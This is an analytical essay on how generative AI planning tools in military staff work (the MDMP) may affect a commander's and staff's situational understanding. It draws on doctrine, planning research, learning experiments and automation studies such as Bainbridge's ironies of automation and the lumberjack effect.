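# Using generative AI in military staff planning without weakening the commander's understanding of the situation

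## What a commander must understand and how a staff plans

Military staff planning turns a mission from a higher headquarters into orders for subordinate units. In an army brigade, which has some 3,000 to 5,000 soldiers, a few dozen officers and sergeants read the order from above, study the enemy and the ground, draft candidate plans, look for their weak points and write up the one the commander picks. Many staffs now have a generative AI tool, which uses a large language model to draft text, options or plans on request.

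Generative AI can write in minutes an order that used to take a staff hours. But planning also has to give the commander enough understanding of the situation to judge the plan and to change it when the enemy does something unexpected, and receiving a good plan may not provide that understanding.

### Awareness, models and understanding

A mental model is a person's working picture of how a situation is structured and how it will respond. People use it to explain and predict events. Situation awareness is narrower and applies to a particular moment. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: noticing what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what will follow. Situational understanding is the army's term for the commander's grasp, reached through judgment, of a situation and how its parts relate.

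Suppose a brigade is defending a river line. It has blown the bridges, but the enemy could still cross at a northern or a southern site. A single battalion waits in reserve between them. At dusk a drone films enemy bridging trucks near the northern site. A commander with good situation awareness notices the trucks, understands that they indicate a crossing, and expects one there before dawn. That expectation rests on a mental model in which tanks need a bridge, a bridge takes hours to build, and the reserve needs ninety minutes to reach either site. Situational understanding adds a judgement about how the facts relate to each other. The trucks are in the open, and no artillery has moved up behind them. They may be there to draw the reserve north, and if it goes, it will not get back in time to stop a crossing in the south. A commander can therefore misunderstand the battle even when the screen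 in the command post shows every truck correctly.

The main American text on this subject, the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019), defines situational understanding as the result of applying analysis and judgement to relevant information to determine how the variables of a situation relate. These variables include the mission, the enemy, the terrain, the troops and the time available. Processing turns data into information, analysis turns information into knowledge, and judgement turns knowledge into understanding, the highest level. *Mission Command* also ties understanding to action: "Understanding is knowing enough about the situation to change it by applying action."

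Software has helped with the lower levels of the hierarchy for decades. In 2019, the Army wrote that tacit knowledge, the personal experience behind intuition and adaptation, resides in individuals, "not technology". Staffs did not yet have a tool that could write a plausible paragraph on what the bridging trucks mean, so the Army's text cannot settle whether reading such a paragraph gives a commander the same understanding as working it out.

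### Mission command

In mission command, a commander states the purpose and intent and leaves subordinates free to decide how to achieve them. The idea came from the Prussian army, whose reformers debated for decades after Napoleon's victory at Jena how to run large armies over wide battlefields. They came to see that the officer on the spot often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Their method, *Auftragstaktik*, entered the German drill regulation of 1888. A commander gave a subordinate a clear goal, the resources for it and a time limit, and the subordinate planned the rest. The army expected the subordinate to act on what he saw, even against earlier instructions, as long as he served the higher commander's intent.

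The U.S. Army traces its doctrine to this source and gives the same reason for it, that no plan covers every case and no one person can keep up with the decisions that combat demands. Commanders can adjust how much freedom they give subordinates. A river crossing or an air assault needs tight central control, while a pursuit needs much less. NATO shares the approach. The USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team's *ARCH CDA CANON ADP CROSSWALK* (2026), an unofficial draft from the US Army's command in Europe and Africa, still lists the 2019 text and pairs it with the command sections of NATO's AJP-3.

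Commanders who gave their subordinates freedom still had to make some decisions themselves. The German field regulation of 1935, which the Americans quote, forbade a commander to surrender "those decisions for which he alone is responsible". Its drafters were thinking of delegation to other officers, but a commander who signs a machine's plan without being able to judge it has, in effect, surrendered such a decision.

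An operation depends heavily on the commander's intent, a short statement of its purpose, key tasks and desired end state. Under American doctrine, commanders prepare it personally, deliver it face to face where they can, and keep it to about a paragraph so that soldiers two levels down can remember it. Field Marshal Slim, who led the British Fourteenth Army in Burma, recalled that dozens of operation orders went out in his name, but that the only part he wrote himself was the paragraph on intention. His practice is a useful precedent for deciding what to delegate. A language model can produce a fluent intent paragraph, but the end state has to describe where the brigade should stand in relation to the enemy, the ground and the population when the fighting stops. Subordinates will risk lives on that description, and a commander who has not worked it out cannot answer their questions about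 it.

Subordinates ask questions, and doctrine encourages them to. Dialogue builds and maintains a shared understanding of the situation, the purpose and the problem. The Army's historical example is the letters Ulysses Grant and William Sherman exchanged in April 1864. Grant told Sherman to break up Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources, but left the method to him. Sherman replied with a plan and his understanding of its purpose, which was to keep Johnston too busy to spare troops against the other Union armies. Soldiers would now call this a brief-back, in which someone explains a plan in their own words to show they have understood it. It works only if the listener knows the situation well enough to notice a mistake.

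Disciplined initiative is the duty to follow the plan until it no longer suits the situation, and then to act within the commander's intent without waiting for permission. In July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots scattered American paratroopers far from their drop zones in Sicily. They could no longer follow their plan, but small groups still served its purpose by attacking whatever enemy they found, and some German reports put their strength at ten times the true figure. The commander must also respond when subordinates take the initiative. When a battalion at the river leaves its position to attack a half-built bridge, the brigade commander has minutes to decide whether the attack serves the purpose and what the other battalions must now do differently.

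Practice has often fallen short of this doctrine. General Townsend, then head of the Army's training and doctrine command, admitted in the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere".

### The seven steps of the planning process

The US Army uses the military decision-making process (MDMP) for deliberate planning. This seven-step method runs from receiving a mission to issuing the order. FM 5-0, the Army's planning manual, calls the commander "the most important participant in the MDMP", and a former commander repeats the line in the Army's *Leading Sustainment Formations*.

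The process begins with *receipt of mission*. A former Army trainer who watched 34 field-grade officers lead their staffs through the process describes this step in From the Green Notebook's *Field Grade Tales From a Former OC/T* (2018). The commander and key staff attend a briefing at the higher headquarters. The executive officer, who runs the staff, organises it for planning. Each section updates its running estimate, a continuous assessment of its own area, such as intelligence or supply. The commander gives initial guidance, and the operations officer sends subordinate units a warning order so they can start preparing. According to the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders, the commander's initial guidance covers how to divide the time, whether to shorten the process and what information to seek first.

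The *Military Decision Making Process Brief*, a set of older training slides, places the one-third/two-thirds rule at this step. Under this rule, a headquarters may use at most a third of the time before an operation for its own planning and must leave the rest to its subordinates. A brigade with 48 hours must issue its order within 16, which leaves its battalions 32. If the battalions apply the same rule, they can use 10 hours and 40 minutes and leave their companies a little over 21 hours. If the brigade staff runs four hours late, its subordinates have four fewer hours to look at the ground, rehearse and sleep.

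*Mission analysis* is the step in which the staff works out what is asked, what is known and assumed, and what limits apply. The Center for Army Lessons Learned breaks it into 18 tasks. The staff reads the higher headquarters' order for specified tasks and for implied tasks, which are unstated but which the mission requires. For example, an order to hold the river may imply moving civilians away from the crossing sites. The intelligence section analyses enemy, terrain, weather and population, while other staff members list constraints, shortfalls, risks, facts and assumptions. The staff then briefs the commander and proposes a problem statement and a mission statement. The commander responds with an initial intent and planning guidance.

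Meanwhile, the commander is supposed to do a separate analysis. According to the handbook, this supplies "a frame of reference that helps to quickly assess the staff's work". This check is built into the process, and it depends on the commander forming an independent picture of the situation. If the commander and staff both start from the same machine summary of the order from higher headquarters, they are both likely to miss whatever it left out.

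In *course of action development*, the staff builds candidate plans for accomplishing the mission, each called a course of action, or COA. The Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning* describes the equivalent Marine step, in which planners array friendly and enemy forces, give each subordinate unit a purpose and then its tasks, divide the operation into phases, and fix the control measures. Their starting inputs include the commander's intent and guidance on which kinds of options to develop. Without that guidance, planners can spend hours on an option the commander would have rejected immediately.

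*Course of action analysis* is better known as wargaming. The staff steps through a COA against the enemy's likely responses to find where it fails. The executive officer usually runs the wargame. The operations officer moves friendly units, the intelligence officer plays the enemy as a thinking opponent, and the other sections say how much fuel and ammunition each move would use or how many casualties it would cause. The commander may set the critical events to examine, and learns most by attending. In the river example, somebody would send the reserve north because of the bridging trucks, and the intelligence officer would then cross in the south.

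During *course of action comparison*, the staff scores the remaining options against criteria it set earlier, such as speed, risk or simplicity, and agrees on a recommendation. The commander's guidance shapes how much weight each criterion gets. At *course of action approval*, the commander alone decides whether to take an option, change it, combine it with another or send the staff back to begin again. The commander must also decide how much risk to accept and may not leave that decision to the staff. The commander also refines the intent and gives final guidance.

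The last step is *orders production, dissemination and transition*. The staff writes the order under the standard headings of situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. The commander reviews and approves it, subordinate commanders explain it back to the commander, and the planners hand it to the officers who will direct the operation. American joint headquarters use the joint planning process, and NATO headquarters use the operations planning process. Both name the steps differently but follow much the same order.

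The U.S. Army's *The Operations Process* (2022) explains that the commander and staff keep assessing the operation and revising the plan while it runs. But they revise the plan differently from how they made it. The U.S. Army classes the MDMP as analytic decision making, which generates options and compares them, and warns that this approach is poorly suited to execution because a change in conditions may force the staff to evaluate everything again. In a fast fight, commanders rely on intuition, recognising a pattern from experience and settling for an acceptable answer. A commander at the river at three in the morning has no time for the 18 tasks of mission analysis and has to work from the understanding of the situation he or she already has. Many officers believe that commanders gain this understanding by making the plan, a claim that needs to be tested separately.

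Staffs rarely plan as the manuals prescribe, so anyone judging whether AI tools do harm needs to compare them with what staffs actually do. *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)* (Scott, 2024) says that so many battalion planners are young and inexperienced that one primary planner typically ends up planning the operation, focusing on movement and manoeuvre, with modest, poorly coordinated help from the other sections. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026) reports that divisions struggle to man their planning cells and to understand what each cell is for. A decade earlier, the Center for Army Lessons Learned found that units short of time often left out whole steps. A commander who had little understanding of a plan the staff made by hand may lose little if AI produces the next one, and might even gain if the tool does the steps the staff would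 have skipped.

### The tools and how far they have spread

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. For planning, developers give the model doctrine, the higher headquarters' order and current data on units, terrain and supply, then ask for a product such as a summary of tasks, a draft estimate or a set of COAs. Some systems run several copies of a model as agents, each with its own job and access to other software. One might handle the intelligence officer's tasks, another might check the fuel figures, and a third might assemble the draft.

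These uses differ in their degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does and where that task falls between gathering information and acting. Searching a library of regulations is near the low end, while recommending a course of action is much higher and takes over work that a commander would normally take part in.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, uses COA-GPT, an experimental tool that generates courses of action, as his example. He expects real gains in speed and in the number of options, but objects that predictions rest on past experience and so cannot show when an adversary will act unconventionally or irrationally. The point is sound, but as he presents it, it also applies to predictions by human intelligence analysts. It becomes an argument about AI in particular only if people are slower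 to notice that an adversary has surprised them, or respond worse, when a machine made the prediction.

A US Army doctrine writer told colleagues to treat the AI tool like "a resourceful and motivated young officer who might not know all the information" (DefenseScoop, 2026). This is sensible advice, but it assumes that the user knows enough to catch the tool's errors.

The US Department of War, as the defence department now calls itself, has quickly fielded a general-purpose AI platform, GenAI.mil. In May 2026 the department's chief digital and AI officer, Stanley (2026), told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that the platform had passed 1.2 million users and 60,000 agents, and had delivered training to more than 30,000 people, or roughly one user in forty. By late June his office, CDAO (2026), reported over 1.6 million users and hundreds of thousands of agents. These totals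 include civilians and contractors and cover every kind of office work, so they measure access to such a tool and give almost no indication of how many brigade staffs plan with one.

Agent Network, which the department launched in June 2026, comes closer to the commander. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and use the results to give commanders options "within seconds". The system is for battle management and targeting, not for writing a full campaign plan. The department stresses that the system does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders keep authority over every decision, but the announcement leaves open whether a commander who has seen an option for only a few seconds understands it.

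The American Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data on one display, had more than 50,000 users by Stanley's May count. NATO bought its own version from the software company Palantir in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's operations. As evidence of Maven's success in the 2026 war with Iran, Stanley cited more than 13,000 targets struck and a reduction from weeks to hours in the time needed to coordinate targeting across the theatre. He gave no measure of what the commanders using it understood.

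### A test for the commander

A commander's understanding can be measured by asking whether, after planning with generative AI, the commander can still explain the situation, predict how it will change and repair the plan unaided.

At the river, an examiner might wait until the staff has finished its order with the tool's help, then switch the tool off, put the slides away and ask the commander to brief back why the reserve is where it is and what would make that the wrong place. The examiner then says that the enemy has started shelling the southern bank, and asks the commander to predict what the enemy and the brigade's own battalions will do in the next three hours. Finally, the examiner overturns one of the plan's assumptions by saying that the road north has flooded and the reserve now needs four hours instead of ninety minutes. The commander has ten minutes to change the plan.

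Different failures would point to different causes. A commander who defends the tool's forecast against a drone report that contradicts it shows automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. A commander who accepts that the road has flooded but shifts the reserve by only a kilometre or two may be anchoring, which means staying close to the first answer seen even after reasons to leave it appear. A commander who cannot begin without the tool is showing the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people perform slowly or poorly when they take back a task that automation has been doing.

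The same examiner would have to ask the same questions of commanders whose staffs planned without the AI tool in the same number of hours. Some of those commanders will fail too, so only the difference between the groups is evidence for or against the tool.

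## Why making a plan builds understanding

The worry about machine-made plans comes from an argument with four premises:

1. Working on a plan creates much of the understanding that a commander needs to carry it out.
2. Generative AI tools can now do that work.
3. Reading the finished plan, or hearing a briefing on it, does not replace the work.
4. The commander will need the understanding during the operation, because plans fail on contact with the enemy.

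If all four premises hold, a headquarters could issue a better order in half the time but have a commander who is less able to fight the battle. Each premise can be partly true, though, and some have much better evidence than others.

### What planners learn by planning

On 14 November 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower spoke to a conference of the National Defense Executive Reserve, civilian executives who would join the government in an emergency. He told a story to illustrate a statement he had heard long before in the Army, which the Eisenhower Library gives as "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." Shtar's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning is Everything* reprints what he said next. Eisenhower explained that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so it will not happen the way anyone planned for it. He said the first step is to throw the plans out of the window, but people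 who have not been planning "can't start to work, intelligently at least".

Eisenhower was repeating a soldier's saying and supported it only with experience. He claimed that planning prepares people to start again after the plan has failed, as a commander must when the enemy crosses the river at an unexpected place.

John Schmitt, a former Marine officer, and the psychologist Gary Klein came to a similar view from several years of studies of Army, Navy and Marine command posts at work. In *A Recognitional Planning Model* (1999), they concluded that one of the main benefits of planning "has nothing to do with generating a plan". People who plan learn how a problem is structured, and so develop judgement about it.

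Schmitt and Klein's best evidence comes from headquarters where different people planned and executed. In a large headquarters, a future plans section may draft a concept and pass it to a future operations section, which writes the order and passes it to the current operations section, which runs the battle. Schmitt and Klein saw much of the planners' understanding being lost at each handover. The officers running the battle often ignored the documents they received, because they had taken no part in the planning and did not follow the logic. These were observers' judgements, without a comparison group or a test of what anyone understood. But a staff that receives a machine's plan is in a similar position, and these handovers failed to pass on much of the understanding even though the planners were competent people working in the same building.

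Klein's wider research suggests how the learning happens. In *Naturalistic Decision Making*, Klein (2008) recalls that he and his colleagues went into the field to find out how people make hard decisions with little time and poor information, instead of starting from a formal model of choice. They developed the recognition-primed decision model from studies of fire commanders in the 1980s. In this model, an experienced commander recognises a situation as a familiar kind, thinks of an action that usually works, and imagines carrying it out. If the commander foresees no problems, they act. Otherwise, they adjust the action or consider another, and take the first one that will do, without scoring several options against each other.

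Wheaton and Morningstar, in the Army War College's online journal War Room, cite Klein's own description of the model as a blend of intuitive pattern matching and deliberate simulation. At the river, the commander recognises that bridging trucks mean a crossing. In the simulation, the commander imagines sending the reserve north and then hearing that the enemy is crossing in the south, and realises that the reserve would already be ninety minutes up the road. Planning mostly adds the simulation, because commanders learn the patterns over a career and making this week's plan can add little to them.

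Schmitt and Klein turned the model into a planning method. The commander, perhaps with a few trusted advisers, works out the mission and sketches a single course of action at the same time, because trying out a solution clarifies the problem. The staff then checks whether the idea is feasible and breaks it into tasks for subordinate units. Next, everyone who will run the battle wargames the plan against several enemy actions. Schmitt and Klein never saw a wargame lead planners to reject a course of action, since bad ones had already failed by then. They valued wargames because they let participants learn and rehearse.

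The same observations also count against a strong version of the first premise. Schmitt and Klein watched planners grasp some missions at once, with little or no analysis. In one case, a division's four-officer planning cell took 35 minutes to produce an order changing the plan, because they saw immediately what had to change. They may have been that fast because they had already worked on the operation, or simply because they had years of experience. A veteran commander in a familiar kind of fight may therefore learn little from planning it. But the War Room article warns that recognition misleads people in unfamiliar situations, and it cites Philip Tetlock's finding that experience had almost no correlation with accuracy in geopolitical forecasting. Planning should matter most to a commander whose experience does not fit the enemy or the terrain.

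### The generation effect

People who argue that officers must write their own plans often cite the generation effect, the finding that people remember what they produce better than what they only read. Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf described it in 1978. In a recent experiment, reported in *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry* (Grudzien and Unsworth, 2025), 41 students saw pairs of related words for five seconds each. In half the pairs, the second word was missing its vowels, so students had to turn "R_ _m" into "Room". Later, they saw the first word of each pair and typed the second. They recalled 54 percent of the words they had completed and 49 percent of those they had read.

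Even this small advantage disappeared when Grudzien and Unsworth gave one group of students only incomplete words and another group only complete ones. Both groups recalled 56 percent, although the students filling in vowels worked harder, judging by how far their pupils widened. Averaged over many studies, there is still an advantage between separate groups, but it is about half as large as when the same people do both tasks. The comparison between separate groups more closely resembles comparing a staff that writes its own plans with one that receives them.

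Results with real texts are worse for the theory. *Does text generation improve learning from expository text?* (Schindler and Richter, 2025) reports seven experiments with a total of 631 participants, who either read short passages from a psychology textbook or put their scrambled sentences back in order. Reordering never improved recall, and in four experiments it made recall worse. In one of those four, participants who read the passages recalled 34 percent of the ideas a week later, compared with 25 percent for those who reordered them. On multiple-choice questions, the reordering group did better in one experiment and worse in another.

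The participants' comments suggest a reason. Some solved the puzzle without thinking much about what the text meant, by looking for sentences that began with a number or by putting examples last. Staff officers can do the same when they paste tasks from the higher headquarters' order into a template. They may learn very little from the document even though they produced it themselves.

Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues (2018) offer another explanation in *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials*. They accept that people learn simple material better when they produce answers themselves, citing an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations over 86 studies. But they argue that this fails when a learner must hold many connected elements in mind at once, because the extra work uses up the memory needed for learning. An equation such as 2*x* + 5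 = 3 has a dozen or more elements for a beginner but only one for an expert, who knows the whole pattern. A brigade plan has far more connections than an equation. If they are right, an experienced colonel might gain from building a plan unaided, while a new captain would do better to study a good one first.

The participants in these experiments did not make plans or change them afterwards, so the results cannot refute what Schmitt and Klein saw. The results do show that having written something is a poor indicator of understanding it. The first premise is plausible if "working on a plan" means testing how its parts affect one another, but doubtful if it means writing the text.

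### What the tools can do and what a reader gets

In 1999 Schmitt and Klein expected software to help work out the details of a plan and produce the documents, but they thought inventing the course of action took creativity that no procedure could supply. Tools now do that part too. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system produced courses of action in under a minute, and assessors rated 97 percent of its solutions viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their solutions were rated viable. A vendor had cleaned the data beforehand, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. Even so, AI can produce courses of action. Whether it can also replace what staff learn by developing them depends on how much of that they can learn by reading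 the result.

A finished order is a poor record of the thinking behind it. For example, someone reading an order might learn that the reserve will wait at the crossroads between the two crossing sites. The officer who planned this also knows that the staff first wanted the reserve in the north, why they changed their minds, and that the plan depends on one road staying dry. Those facts matter most when the plan has to change, but the standard order format has no place for most of them.

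In *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2* (2024), a paper on large-scale combat operations from the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues reported that briefings frequently end with the commander still knowing too little to make a decision. They mostly blamed poor running estimates, in which staffs recite figures, such as the percentage of vehicles that work, without drawing conclusions from them. Junior officers may not know what the operation is about, and some commanders cannot or will not explain what they need.

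This finding is about bad briefings and does not prove that briefings cannot convey understanding. Villanueva and colleagues gave no count of how often briefings fail, and they recommended better ones that put conclusions and recommendations first. In their example, if the facts are two, four and three, the staff should brief the commander on the answer, nine. A language model is good at drawing a conclusion from a page of figures, so it might well improve these briefings. But Villanueva and colleagues added that staff officers must be able to show their work when asked, and an officer who had pasted in the model's answer could not do that.

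During a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026, *AI Command and Staff*) watched a team ask Donovan, a tool then running the now outdated model GPT-4o, for a solution early in the game. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team noticed half an hour into play, and even then one member answered, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. This is an anecdote about one team, as Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge. Human planners also overlook supply, and a newer model might not have made the mistake. But someone who had added up the resources by hand would have had a reason beyond the plan's source to trust or distrust it.

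Research on students is mixed. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* (2025) describes one study in which undergraduates using ChatGPT reported feeling more engaged but scored lower on a test than a group who studied in the usual way. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (2026), a review, reports an experiment in which people who watched a teaching video alongside a machine-made summary or mind map did better on an immediate test than people who had only the video. Those viewers had the source as well as the summary, unlike a commander who reads a summary and skips the order from higher headquarters.

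So the third premise is too strong. Reading a plan can teach a good deal, perhaps more than drafting one clumsily. But it teaches the reader least about what the planners rejected and what the plan depends on, unless somebody writes that down or the reader looks for it.

### Whether the commander will need it

Few soldiers dispute that plans fail on contact with the enemy. Eisenhower told the Chamber of Commerce that the only thing we know about war is that it always comes in a way we did not expect, and gave Pearl Harbor as his example. That example also shows a limit of planning. If nobody had imagined the attack, planning could not have prepared anyone for it. At best, it had taught the planners where the ships, fuel and aircraft were and how long things took.

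Planning can even be a hindrance, because people who have worked all night on a plan may be reluctant to abandon it. Doctrine has sometimes encouraged this reluctance. War Room quotes a US Army manual from the eve of the Second World War that told commanders to act quickly on incomplete information and not to change a decision "without some compelling reason". A commander with no attachment to a machine's plan might drop it sooner.

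A more serious challenge to the fourth premise is that a tool able to write a plan in under a minute can write another when the first one fails. Sometimes it will. But the network may be down, a risk that Richards and Arrington raise for any headquarters that relies on AI. The system may also have no data yet on what has changed, such as a road that a battalion commander has just reported destroyed over the radio. Even when the tool produces a new plan, someone has to decide within minutes whether to send several thousand people to carry it out. Better tools reduce the need to write a new plan by hand much more than they reduce the need to judge one.

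### Human staffs already draft the options

Commanders have long received options that other people drafted. The US Army has used a formal estimate of the situation since 1909, and by 1960, as War Room recounts, its staff manual called for estimates from the personnel, intelligence, operations, logistics and civil affairs officers as well as the commander. In today's MDMP, the staff still drafts the options and recommends one. If receiving a finished plan leaves a commander without understanding, commanders have lacked it for generations, and replacing the staff's draft with a machine's may not reduce their understanding any further.

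Critics of the human process supply plenty of evidence for this objection. Schmitt and Klein complained that it reduces the commander to choosing from a menu, although an earlier study by Klein's team had found that the commander could produce better options than the staff in a fraction of the time. Doctrine asks for three courses of action, so staffs often invent two bad ones to go with the one they want. Schmitt recalls in a memoir in ShadowBox Training's *RPD* that an unwritten rule put the preferred option in the middle. The battalion commander once picked the absurd option, hoping it would surprise the enemy, and the battalion did badly in the exercise. People had made all three options and the staff was in the room, but the commander did not know that the absurd one was filler.

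Even before AI, a plan could look better understood than it was. ComplexDiscovery's *The great prompter has a plan for everything* recalls that in 2010 H. R. McMaster, then a brigadier general, warned that PowerPoint slides, which were then all made by people, create "the illusion of understanding".

The objection largely holds for the commander alone. A commander who used to spend an hour choosing among the staff's options, and now spends an hour choosing among an AI's, spends just as long thinking. Defenders of the human staff have three replies, all based on what the officers around the commander contribute.

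One reply is that human staff officers keep the understanding they gain from planning. The operations officer who argued for the crossroads is still there at three in the morning to explain why the reserve must not move yet. Wilcox and Metcalf add that good staff officers "own" the problem because soldiers' lives depend on their work. The reply is weaker for a large headquarters, where the planners may hand the battle to others before it starts.

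When people write the plan, the commander can also question them. A commander who doubts the plan can ask the logistics officer whether the fuel is there, and tell from the answer how sure the officer is.

When staff officers plan together, others can also see where they disagree. If the intelligence officer thinks a group of trucks is a decoy and the operations officer does not, the commander learns from their argument which assumption is uncertain. A single AI-generated draft may mention only one view in passing, which hides the uncertainty. Some staffs resolve their disagreements before the commander arrives, and then a human draft can hide it too.

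Current tools also let the commander question the machine at length, which greatly weakens the reply about questioning. The tool is available at any hour, has no career to protect, and can explain the fuel figures as many times as needed. Some evidence suggests that such exchanges can teach. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* (2026) pooled 12 trials with 955 students and found that personal learning aids built on language models raised knowledge scores by about half a standard deviation. The review rates the certainty as very low, and the trials varied so much that a new one could easily show harm. Questioning a model also still differs from questioning staff. When a commander asks why the reserve is at the crossroads, the model generates a new explanation, which may be sensible but not the actual reason the plan put it there. Officers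 also invent reasons after the fact, but colleagues who were in the room can contradict them.

Generative AI can supply some of the disagreement that a commander would see among staff during planning. The commander can tell the tool to criticize its own plan, or set up several agents to argue. But copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots, and somebody has to ask them to argue, whereas a logistics officer who will have to find the trucks may object without being asked.

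The reply that officers hold the understanding is still almost entirely right, because an hour of questioning informs only the person who asks the questions. The thirty other people in the command post learn nothing from it, yet they will run the battle while the commander is asleep, out of contact or dead.

### Three different losses

A headquarters that plans with generative AI can lose the commander's mental model, the staff's models, or the model they share, and can lose one without losing the others.

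Commanders risk weakening their own understanding of the situation mainly when they give up work they used to do. Those who start from the tool's summary instead of doing the separate analysis that doctrine prescribes lose the understanding that analysis would have given them, unless they never did it anyway.

The staff's understanding of the situation can weaken even when the commander is deeply involved. A commander could spend two hours with the tool, test every assumption, and give the staff an excellent plan to format. The logistics officer would then never have worked out that the reserve has fuel for one move, not two. Richards and Arrington want smaller, more expert staffs and would start by applying AI to the running estimate, while keeping the people who coordinate the information and are accountable for it. They also warn that a small staff may not have the depth to absorb the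 loss of a section chief during a crisis. When officers stop compiling the estimate, those who used to think about what the numbers meant lose more understanding than those who only read out percentages. This loss is separate from any decline in skill over the years.

The shared model lets people in different places predict one another's decisions without talking. Wilcox and Metcalf count shared understanding, with trust and disciplined initiative, among the foundations of mission command. It can fail even when each person understands a version of the plan. Suppose the operations officer and the commander of the northern battalion each question the tool at length about the river plan, but do so separately. The operations officer concludes that the reserve is there to stop a crossing in the south, and the battalion commander concludes that it will support any attack on a bridge in the north.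 Each could brief back a coherent plan. If they had argued over a map together, they would probably have found the difference that afternoon. Instead, they find it when the battalion attacks the half-built bridge and no reserve arrives. An examiner who questioned only the brigade commander would miss the difference. To find it, the examiner would have to ask both officers separately what would make the reserve move, and compare their answers.

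## What research on automation predicts

Pilots and power-plant operators faced this problem decades before staff officers did. Machines took over most of their work, which they then had to take back at short notice when something went wrong. Researchers have measured how well people do this, and their results suggest which planning steps a staff can hand to a machine with the least risk to the commander's understanding.

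### The ironies of automation

Engineers often automate a process because they consider its human operators slow and unreliable. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operators, including emergencies. The operators then have to handle the hardest cases with little practice.

To take over from an automated system, operators need long-term knowledge of how the plant behaves. They develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. They also need a picture of what the plant is doing now, which takes time to build. This picture consists more of predictions and decisions they have worked out from the readings than of the readings themselves. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has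 to step in suddenly must act on very little information.

A commander gets much of this current picture from planning, and won't have fifteen minutes to spare to acquire it when the enemy is halfway across the river.

Asking people to supervise the machine doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Making them keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Some staff officers recite vehicle figures in briefings the same way. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the people supervising it cannot check its decisions in detail and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

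Bainbridge ran no experiment of her own for the paper, and part of her argument concerns manual skills that have no counterpart in planning. But she also discussed computers that only give advice, which is closer to what a planning tool does. She wrote that people following advice react more slowly and in a less integrated way than people who can work out the sequence of actions themselves.

### The out-of-the-loop experiment

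In 1995 Mica Endsley, who had defined the three levels of situation awareness, and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument. Their participants chose routes in a simulated car-navigation task. Some worked alone, and others had an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a decision. The system either suggested a route, acted once the participant agreed, acted unless the participant objected, or decided everything itself. Then the system failed, and the participants had to choose routes on their own.

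Participants who had left the decisions to the system took longer to decide after it failed, and their situation awareness was lower. They had noticed the relevant facts about as well as other participants, but understood less of what the facts meant. These effects were smaller when people shared control with the system. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving an answer.

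This is close to what critics of machine-made plans fear, because the participants understood less even though they could still see the data. But their performance suffered through delay, and a few seconds matter less to a brigade staff than to a driver. The experiment also could not show which parts of a job are safest to automate, because the expert system always worked on the same decision.

### Four stages and eighteen experiments

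In 2000 the engineer Thomas Sheridan and the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens divided the work that a machine can take over into four stages. At the river they would look like this:

1. *Gathering information*: the machine picks out the bridging trucks from hours of drone film.
2. *Analysing information*: it concludes that the enemy will probably cross in the north.
3. *Selecting an action*: it recommends sending the reserve north.
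4. *Carrying out the action*: it transmits the order to the reserve battalion.

The degree of automation can also vary within each stage. A tool that offers three options leaves more of the choice to people than one that names the best option.

Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues used this scheme in 2014 to pool 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated, ranked the results, and calculated how well the rankings agreed. Their measure, Kendall's tau, looks at every possible pair of versions. Let *C* be the number of pairs in which the more automated version has the higher result, *D* the number in which it has the lower result, and *n* the number of versions. Then

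τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Four versions make six pairs. If more automation goes with better performance in five pairs and worse performance in one, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A tau of 1 means the rankings by automation and by performance match exactly, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Ties, which were common in these experiments, require a small correction.

Across the experiments, tau averaged 0.51 for routine performance, when the automation worked. It averaged −0.34 for performance after the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, and −0.29 for situation awareness. If there had been no ties, 0.51 would mean that the more automated version did better in about three out of four pairs, and −0.34 that it did worse in about two out of three. Wickens and his colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

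These figures show how consistently the harm appeared but not how large it was, because the researchers ranked results only by whether the differences were statistically significant. Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. Some of this evidence was indirect, because the researchers counted certain mistakes, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness.

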